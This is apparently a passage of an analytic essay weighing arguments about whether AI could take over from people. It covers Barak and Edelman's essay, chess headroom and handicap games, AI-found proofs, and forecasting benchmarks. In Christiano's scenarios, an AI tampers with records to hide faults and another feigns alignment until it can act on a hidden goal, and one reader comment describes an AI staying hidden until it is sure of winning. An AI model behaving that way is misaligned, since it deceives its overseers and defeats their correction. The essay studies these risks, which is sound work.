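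*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes the most detailed case for steps 3 and 4. They respond to the fear that AI systems will take control of the world from people. For the sake of argument, they accept that AI will far surpass today's people in many fields and that someone could build an AI that plans over years.

They distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits soon after the work is done. Examples include winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given amount of traffic, and choosing stocks for next week. Long-term goals include raising a company's market value over a decade or a country's GDP over a generation. Nobody can be confident that a strategy for such a goal is good until someone has carried it out.

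Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They mainly dispute the second. If AIs with short-term goals are just as useful, people will have them, and an AI trying to take over will have to defeat people who have very good engineers, analysts and security systems.

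They illustrate this with two imagined ways for AI to help run a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve some measure that people understand. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human chief executive would decide. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can summarise, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after considering a vast number of possible replies. The company would have to follow it blindly for years to benefit.

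Barak and Edelman find the adviser plausible but see little evidence that the elaborate strategies would work. They expect AI engineers to be more valuable than either. They say an AI's advantage over a human chief executive would be much smaller than a chess program's advantage over a human player, but they don't say the AI would be worse than a person.

One commenter on the essay raised a dilemma about this picture. The head of Amazon might read 1,000 pages of reports a day, while the commenter estimated that an AI could absorb about 30 million times as much of the company's data. If bringing all this information together in one place is valuable, an AI chief executive has an advantage. If short-term AIs can do most of that work for a human chief executive, they are in effect running the company.

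Barak's replies to other commenters suggest a partial answer. He said that people choose leaders largely for how well the leaders' interests match their own, so an AI would have to be much better than a human candidate to overcome distrust. That distrust may keep people in charge, but it doesn't tell us how much extra thinking improves a strategy.

### Skill and the horizon

Barak and Edelman support step 3 by sketching a curve of how much skill, data and computation a planner needs to predict events as well as possible at each horizon. The curve rises at first because more distant events are harder to predict. It falls once chaos makes events unpredictable, because a simple rule then does as well as any other method. For example, a detailed model is very useful for predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day next year the seasonal average is about as good. Barak and Edelman also cite the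 psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters spend their effort on questions that are neither easy nor hopeless.

Another commenter proposed a correction, arguing that the skill needed for the best possible prediction usually keeps rising with the horizon, but the *benefit* of extra skill rises and then falls. Suppose two planners answer yes-or-no questions about the future, and their advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with the horizon. It falls to 37% of its starting level after one year for the weaker planner and after two years for the stronger one.

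| Horizon | Weaker planner is right | Stronger planner is right |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 96% | 98% |
| One year | 68% | 80% |
| Ten years | 50.0% | 50.3% |

The stronger planner gains most at around a year and almost nothing at ten years, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But if its advantage took ten years to shrink that far, the stronger planner would be right 68% of the time ten years ahead. Step 3 therefore depends both on predictions getting worse with time and on people having found most of what is predictable at long horizons.

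Critics of the essay doubted this. One pointed out that wealth and technology have long kept growing rather than varying randomly around a fixed average, so a planner could use such trends to gain an advantage over decades. Barak replied that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are usually more sensitive to noise, citing theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs.

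Suppose, for example, that a planner relies on claims that are each equally likely to be true or false, and has a 10% chance of misjudging each one. A rule that depends on one claim gives the right answer 90% of the time. A rule that depends on whether an even number of ten claims are true gives the right answer only 55% of the time, because a single mistake reverses the answer. An elaborate plan that works only if every rival makes the expected reply is fragile in the same way.

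But a rule can use many facts without being so fragile. A planner that checks whether most of a large number of facts are true will get the right answer about 80% of the time. Barak's point is therefore a stronger argument against long chains of moves and countermoves than against weighing many considerations at once.

### What human experts can predict

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reviews research on human expertise to estimate how much an AI could improve on it. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people are not necessarily near them.

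Experts need a fairly predictable subject and clear feedback to learn which details of a situation matter and what usually follows from them. Weather forecasters have both and become skilled. Intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and often never find out whether they were right. Some subjects may be too unpredictable for anyone to become skilled at them. In an early study by Tetlock, experts were no better than newspaper readers at forecasting distant political events.

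When a situation is unfamiliar, experts also run simulations in their heads, usually with only about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change as it moved from socialism to a market economy. People with less expertise named only two of these causes and ran no simulation. The professor's main mistake was that he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories. Sotala suggests that an AI could run much larger simulations and add missing causes like this one when its predictions failed.

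Small improvements in reasoning may make forecasts much more accurate. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, although many of them had no special knowledge of the subjects. Sotala argues that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

This is good evidence that most people fall well short of the limit at horizons of up to a year. It is weaker evidence about ten-year strategies, where the experts in Tetlock's early study did badly. Lack of feedback would also limit an AI, which could simulate a thousand causes of a revolution but would have few real revolutions to check the simulation against.

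### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also looked for evidence in people's careers, reasoning that if quick and accurate thinking matters less at long horizons, leaders should need less of it than people in professions with short-term goals. Their data came from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish men's later jobs to their scores on a cognitive test that the army gave them at 18 or 19. The scores run from 1 to 9, and each point is about half a standard deviation.

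| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
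| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The third column is Barak and Edelman's approximate conversion. Dal Bó and colleagues themselves put mayors at 0.68 and members of parliament at 0.84.

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. Heads of large firms scored lower than doctors but earned about three times as much.

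That conclusion doesn't follow if companies also want other qualities in a leader. If a board values ten unrelated traits equally and chooses people who are three standard deviations above average on the total, they will be only about 0.95 standard deviations above average on each trait. Their cognitive scores would look much like those of the Swedish executives, even if every extra point made them better at the job. Dal Bó and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Academic economists and political scientists had high cognitive scores but were among the lowest in the table on the army's leadership score, which psychologists based on an interview.

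Career choices also affect the averages. A very able 18-year-old may prefer medicine to management, and a company can't appoint someone who never applies. The table covers only people who got the jobs, so it doesn't show who would have done them best.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) supports parts of both views. It examined 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. Among the chief executives, all three traits rose almost linearly with firm size and with pay. The study found no sign that cognitive ability stopped mattering above some level.

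But these traits explained little of the difference between one chief executive and another, and only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large firms receive. For every chief executive of a large firm, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of such a firm but didn't get that kind of job. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

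This evidence is weak for a planner far outside the human range. Differences of one or two standard deviations among people may not show what happens when a planner can read everything a company has ever written. Barak agreed that nobody can rule out a leap in performance at some much higher level of intelligence, but saw no evidence for one. Barak and Edelman also give a theoretical reason to doubt it. Above a fairly low threshold, every computer can run the same programs given enough time and memory, so they argue that the power of the whole system matters more than the sophistication of any one part. But that argument allows for enormous differences in speed, and a war plan is useful only if it is finished in time.

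Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the evidence about chief executives was the weakest part of the essay. Edelman agreed that it might be, because good evidence about intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find. He added that even if smarter chief executives did better, people might get the same benefit from short-term AI advisers.

### Reaching distant goals by short steps

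Barak and Edelman also expected that training an AI for distant goals would be hard. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries things and developers reward it for success. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a plan and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The AI will complete a ten-step plan in about 35% of its attempts but a hundred-step plan only about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from on the longer plan. Outside games, it also usually can't return to an earlier position and try again.

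In 2022 they added that reinforcement learning had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. Since then, developers have come to use it widely to train language models to solve mathematical problems and write software, which can take many steps. But in these tasks a computer can often check the results quickly, and the model can try as often as its developers can afford. This progress is therefore stronger evidence against their doubts about reinforcement learning than against their doubts about ten-year strategies.

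However, an AI may not need ten years of practice to plan that far ahead. Christiano suggested that most long-term planning consists of short tasks applied to long-term questions. A planner lists some options, looks for a flaw in the best one and revises it, which may take an afternoon. An AI that is very good at these tasks could produce better long-term plans without training on long-term results, although people would still have to wait to learn whether the plans had worked.

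Short-term skill can also add up to a strategic advantage without any long-term plan. Suppose two companies start out equal, but better engineering lets one grow by 3% a quarter while the other grows by 2%. After ten years the first will be 48% larger, and neither company has to plan more than three months ahead. An AI that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws could likewise gain power through a series of quick, simple attacks.

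Barak and Edelman would reply that rivals can use short-term AI too. If so, no company gains a lasting advantage from it. But this reply implies that extra thinking is valuable, because a company without it would fall behind. Their argument supports the claim that an AI with long-term goals would struggle to defeat people who have equally good tools. It doesn't support step 5 when one side has much more computation than the other.

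Even with equal tools, a single weakness may be enough for an AI to gain a large advantage. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it such an advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. If an AI had a 2% chance of success in each of 100 independent areas, it would have an 87% chance of succeeding in at least one.

But defenders can search for the same weaknesses. If they cut the chance in each area to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. Barak expected computer security to remain a contest in which AI strengthens both attackers and defenders without clearly favouring either. Christiano agreed that defenders might well win in computer security, but feared that other kinds of attack would be harder to prevent.

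### Whether short-term tools stay short-term

Christiano accepted much of the essay. He expected AI's comparative advantage to lie in short, well-defined tasks, and he doubted stories in which an AI defeats humanity with a brilliant strategy. He mainly disagreed with the essay's rejection of the second hypothesis. He thought Barak and Edelman had concentrated on one way it could come true, in which developers who want long-term planners train AIs to pursue long-term goals. He argued that AIs trained for short-term tasks might acquire such goals anyway, and could then be dangerous even with ordinary planning ability.

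Barak and Edelman had accepted that this could happen by accident, but argued that short-term training normally produces short-term behaviour. For example, the language model GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in text written by people. If it were trying to make its predictions come true over a whole page, it could write "blah" repeatedly, since the next word is easy to guess after ten repetitions. It doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

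Christiano described two ways this could fail. In the first, a company rewards an AI for software that appears to work well in its first hour of use, and the AI learns to hide faults by tampering with the records. The company discovers some of the tampering months later and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually detect, which gives it a reason to care about the distant future. He guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

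In the second, an AI happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. It realises that developers will change the goal if it performs badly, so it does what they want until it has an opportunity to act differently. Developers could not use good training results to distinguish it from an AI that shares their goals. Christiano estimated a chance of about 25% that this becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes.

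Edelman answered that tampering would usually hurt the company using the AI, so the company would have good reason to stop it. He also argued that the second hypothesis is true only if concealed long-term goals almost always arise, since people could otherwise use the AIs without them. Christiano replied that people might be unable to tell which AIs those were.

Barak preferred to divide the work among many AIs, with one writing the code, another looking for faults, and people judging the result by simple measures such as how quickly a website loads. Christiano also expected companies to work this way, and was fairly optimistic about it. But he compared the people in charge to a layperson settling an argument between two senior Amazon engineers, both of whom care only about looking good that day.

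## The argument that game curves understate the value of thinking

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same game curves. The rules of a game limit what even the cleverest player can achieve. On this view, science, business and war leave far more room to improve on the best human performance, and people can also act in ways that the known rules don't mention. A given improvement in thinking should therefore be worth more in the real world than in a game.

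### How a game limits the value of skill

Testing this argument requires an exact definition of headroom. For a given task, opponent, starting position and scale for the results, headroom is V* − V, where V* is the best average result that any player with the same information could get and V is the best that anyone has achieved so far.

Noughts and crosses has no headroom against a competent opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. V* and V are therefore both 0.5. (Arbital was an online reference work that covered AI alignment, and Yudkowsky was one of its main contributors.)

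Chess is much harder, but near-perfect players run into the same kind of ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and the strongest engines already draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. Suppose an engine draws 98% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. Its average score is 0.49, and more search could raise that to at most 0.50, a gain of about 7 Elo points.

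Chess also limits how much a player can gain from a weak opponent, because no result is better than a win. Medicine has no such limit, so a drug that cures twice as many patients as the best one on the market is worth much more.

### Yudkowsky on chess and rich domains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepts the usual account of chess, in which exponentially more computing power brings linear gains in search depth and, apparently, in Elo. But he disputes that a machine improving its own intelligence would therefore soon run out of gains. He lists about ten cases, including chess, and they follow different curves. Intel, for example, had to spend exponentially more on research to keep improving its chips, but the chips' computing power doubled faster than the spending did. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law governs the returns to thinking, so nobody should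 pick one historical curve and apply it to AI.

Even in chess, a better program can matter more than a faster computer. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 and performed 2.4 billion.

Yudkowsky expects large gains partly because he sees "great visible headroom" above human intelligence. Evolution shaped human brains to make bows and arrows and to outwit other people, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. People also work together inefficiently, since an expert can't copy a skill into a colleague's brain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky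 later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially.

These are good reasons to think that human brains are far from the best possible thinking machines. They are less useful for estimating how much better the results could be. A person who can't multiply large numbers, for example, can use a calculator.

The other part of the case concerns the domain. *Rich domain*, another Arbital entry, calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

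1. It is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies.
2. What we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule out some event, or show that some goal is out of reach.

Chess meets only the first condition. Nobody can list all the best strategies, but the rules guarantee that no player, however clever, can checkmate on the first move. *Rich domain* ranks noughts and crosses played in the real world above noughts and crosses, chess and Go as pure games, because a real player who can't win on the board has other options. In Arbital's example, a machine could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole rank higher still.

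If richness matters in this way, superhuman programs should discover more that people have missed when the game is richer. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue against expecting large surprises. AlphaZero taught itself the game and beat Stockfish, but it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no shortcut to victory. Its main lessons for human players were to advance the pawns near the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns.

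A reader replied that Go looks different, and suggested extrapolating from noughts and crosses to chess to Go in order of richness. An adult can learn nothing about noughts and crosses from a perfect program, while chess players can learn a little and, according to the reader, Go players can learn more.

The pattern is plausible, but three board games are a small sample, and all three have fixed rules and undisputed results. Extending the pattern to a company or a war assumes that a richer domain contains better strategies without making them much harder to find or recognise. A larger set of options can also leave less time to examine each one.

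### Playing without a queen

Handicap games can show how far chess engines have surpassed people, which ordinary games can't because the engines win nearly all of them. The engine starts without some of its pieces, and the handicap at which the two sides score equally measures the gap in skill. That handicap also shows how large an advantage in resources a weaker player needs to match a stronger one.

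The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this as a casual player with a rating of about 1,100. On equal terms, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish 14 was one in 1.3 million, according to the Elo formula. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine of the ten games they played. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it started without a rook, it went unbeaten for about 50 games before titotal won.

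titotal's experiment against Stockfish was a reply to the claim that people can't expect to beat a much cleverer opponent. When playing with an extra queen, titotal tried to exchange as many pieces as possible. By the usual piece values, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

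However, Stockfish's search assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, which is a poor assumption for a player who is already losing. Suppose a program in a lost position has two possible moves, each of which loses to one reply and draws against any other. A human opponent will find the winning reply 95% of the time after the first move and 60% after the second. The two moves are equally bad against a perfect opponent, but against this person the second raises the program's chance of a draw from 5% to 40%.

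Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, a neural network engine, have since trained versions specially for handicap games. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Program's handicap | Time for each player | Human opponents | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
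| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 71% of 31 games |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

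Of the grandmasters and international masters who took up the queen-for-knight challenge, only Xiong finished ahead. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, could only draw a match of very fast games in which Leela started without its queen, and lost a slightly slower match in which he had an extra rook. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* had calculated that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush AlphaZero if it started without its queen. That is probably still true of slow games, but not of the fastest ones.

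These programs keep the position complicated until their opponents make mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing them to playing while tired, because the human keeps blundering. In the Jerusalem games, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90% or more.

People did much better when they had longer to think. Playing without a rook, the program performed like a player rated 2,909 in the fast games but 2,321 in the slow ones, although it moved quickly in both. In a 60-move game, the people in the slow games had about 24 times as long. That is roughly 430 Elo points for each tenfold increase in human thinking time, compared with the 240 points that Thompson and colleagues found for computing power. The estimate is rough because the two groups of players were very different.

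Handicap chess therefore shows a value of skill that doesn't appear in games between engines. Engines that start level mostly draw, so extra skill hardly affects the result. Extra skill is much more useful to a program that has to beat a fallible person from a lost position. Stockfish's defeats led titotal to underestimate how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, but titotal was right that some advantages are too large to overcome, since no amount of skill can win with only a king. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated 2,600 with an extra knight.

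Nobody knows how large the handicap would be in a real conflict. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology favour the cleverer side, but notes that an AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity. One reader replied that a clever AI would stay hidden until it had made sure of winning, and that people reliably beat the computer in strategy games even when the computer gets extra resources.

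### Strong engines that misjudge simple positions

Chess engines are not perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a "fortress", a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. Someone who has just learned the game can see that it is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as a win for the side with more pieces until its search reaches the draw that the rules declare after 50 moves without progress. Leela reportedly does no better.

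Commenters explained that Stockfish's developers test each change by playing versions of the engine against each other, and that recognising fortresses hasn't won enough games to justify the added complexity. Engines also have different weaknesses. Stockfish did better than Leela on a famous composed endgame from the 1970s (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021).

Stockfish can beat every human player despite these blind spots, so an AI could dominate people in some contest without being perfect at it. Some kinds of improvement are also worth little, since Stockfish could understand fortresses much better and hardly win any more games.

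### What people had missed in mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics and cryptography offer a better test of whether people have left much undiscovered, because anyone can check a proposed answer. The unit distance conjecture, for example, had been unresolved for 80 years before OpenAI's model disproved it.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The statement compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that there is no comparably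 quick way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

A third result had more immediate consequences. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist attack by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break would then take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days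 After RSA-260* (September 2026).

In all three cases, there was a better answer that the best people in the field had not found. This is strong evidence that human experts had not come close to the limit in these subjects. A chess engine that improved by the same amount might have turned only a few more draws into wins.

But unlike a plan to rebuild an economy, mathematics and cryptography meet two of the conditions that make search work in games. The rules of proof don't change, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

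The results are still relevant to the other conditions, because nobody can list all the ideas that a proof might use. They show that a planner can make progress even with an enormous set of options if it can check its answers.

### Whether more search can reach the better answers

Headroom limits the returns to search. If ten times the computation raises the average result from V₁ to V₂, the gain V₂ − V₁ can't be larger than the headroom, V* − V₁. The gain must therefore be small when there is little headroom, though it can also be small when there is plenty.

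Cryptography is the clearest example. Someone guessing a secret 128-bit key has fixed rules, a perfect test for the right answer and almost unlimited room for improvement. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second for a year would have about one chance in 11 billion billion of finding the key, and ten such machines would still have only about one in a billion billion. The attack on HAWK succeeded because the model found a mathematical weakness that made most of the search unnecessary.

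Computer scientists call a general form of this problem P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson and his fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow both believe the answer is no, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November that he felt a proof was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Fortnow kept to his old prediction that neither a person nor a machine will find one in his lifetime.

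Someone who expects large returns can reply that finding a hidden weakness also takes thinking, so extra computation may help with that too. The 2026 results make this believable but don't measure how much it helps. One success after 60 hours doesn't show whether the model would also have succeeded in six hours, or what it could have found in 600. To estimate the returns, researchers would have to give the same model different amounts of computation on many such problems, including ones it fails to solve.

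### When experiments, materials and time set the pace

Even a brilliant idea may need to be tested by experiment, which takes time. Suppose a new drug takes three years of thinking and nine years of laboratory work and trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total from twelve years to nine.

Yudkowsky accepts that fields differ in how much they would gain from faster thinking. Theoretical mathematicians need little except time to think, but particle physicists need accelerators and astronomers need telescopes. He writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be twice as frustrated about telescope time. He suspects that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the scarce resource, its owners would keep it running while the researchers slept. This is some evidence, but a laboratory may also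 close at night because its experiments take time, as when cell cultures need to grow overnight.

He replies that a capable planner held back by slow instruments would invest in faster ones, although building them would take time, and that it could learn more from data people have already collected. Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful, as it did for the company that could afford only ten trials and used computation to choose which designs to try.

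One of Yudkowsky's examples has since been partly tested. He argued that if a machine could work out the structures of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single-protein structures in 2020, and no such technology has followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a far more capable machine that would also know how to use the predictions, but it does show that solving a famous intellectual problem can leave years of other work to do.

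### Actions that nobody has thought of

The claim about actions outside the known rules is the hardest to test. Yudkowsky argues that unknown possibilities should on average help a clever planner, because it will use the good ones and ignore the bad ones. People in the eleventh century didn't imagine most of what people can do today, and he thinks we are no better able to judge the limits of what a mind much cleverer than ours could do.

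Yudkowsky also sees the weakness in this argument. If no evidence could refute it, it would seem just as convincing in a world where useful surprises were rare. He writes that he isn't sure how people could debate the question in a way that would let them discover they lived in such a world. He says his case for rapid self-improvement is supposed to work without this argument.

Yudkowsky points out that if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no other civilisation has visited us, so we have some reason to think nobody will ever discover how to do it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that any machine must obey the conservation of energy, so it has to get its power from somewhere. It also predicts that an AI asked to design a fusion power station would start with known methods, run imperfect simulations and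 then need experiments. These arguments rule out some kinds of magic, but they leave open everything that physics allows and people haven't tried.

*Rich domain* also describes a search by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best designs and keeps the improvements. The algorithm was supposed to make a circuit that produced a regular signal. Instead, it turned the transistors into a radio that picked up a signal from outside. So even a fairly simple search can find an action that its designers never considered. But this search tested real circuits. It could not have discovered the trick in a simulator that left out radio waves, no matter how many designs it tried.

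## Forecasting and persuasion: two predicted limits put to the test

It is hard to test whether people have overlooked valuable actions when nobody knows what those actions are. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think few real-world tasks resemble chess, made two predictions that researchers can check more directly:

1. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections.
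2. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

They mean particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. Beating a lone expert would therefore count for less than beating such a team.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that, unlike chess, forecasting gives fast computers no decisive advantage, because its computational structure is "relatively straightforward". Someone forecasting an election might average the polls, check how far polls have missed in the past and adjust for recent news. A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, and more computation wouldn't produce more polls. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained teams are already close to the irreducible error, the error that the best possible forecaster would still make with the same information. They add that better polls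 would lower this limit.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

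Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, candidates in this position win 70% of the time. A forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average, which is the best possible. A forecast of 60% will average 0.22 and one of 90% will average 0.25, because the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance is added to the 0.21 as a penalty. Better thinking can remove this penalty but not the 0.21, which is irreducible error.

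Nobody knows the true probability of each outcome in a real election, so nobody can tell how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible. Researchers can only compare forecasters with each other.

### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. Half the questions come from forecasting sites, including prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A program generates the other half from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

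The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that superforecasters still outperformed every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

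"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was about 0.15. These results don't rule out a modest human lead. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it needs a statistical adjustment to compare people and machines that answered different questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

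Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives these weaknesses more weight. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams outperform individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

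Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a pure copier would do. On ForecastBench's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, submitting the displayed price unchanged would score about 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to repeat it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. (That price was slightly more accurate than the one in the question, which was ten days older.)

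Copying market prices can't alone explain the best results, however. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, while copying even the later price would have scored only about 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. But only 57 of their market questions have resolved, so one or two surprising events could change the order.

Dominus also found that the average entry did best against the market on questions priced closest to 50%. This fits Tetlock's advice to spend effort on questions that are neither easy nor hopeless. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves a better forecaster little to gain.

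### A contest with fresh human forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly asks a team of ten professional forecasters to answer the same new questions as AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

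This comes closer to the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor described, because it sets a team of trained people against the machines at the same time. It also makes individual bots look weaker, since four of the ten professionals beat every one of them. Adding more bots to the team didn't help either, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Some forecasters have changed their minds about language models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks the models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't. In late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring cup.

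The first prediction has held so far. The best AI systems roughly match trained people on short-term questions, but nobody has shown that they do meaningfully better.

### Parity and headroom

We can't tell from a tie between people and machines whether forecasting is like chess, where programs drew level with the world champion in the 1990s and kept improving, or like noughts and crosses, where people can already play perfectly.

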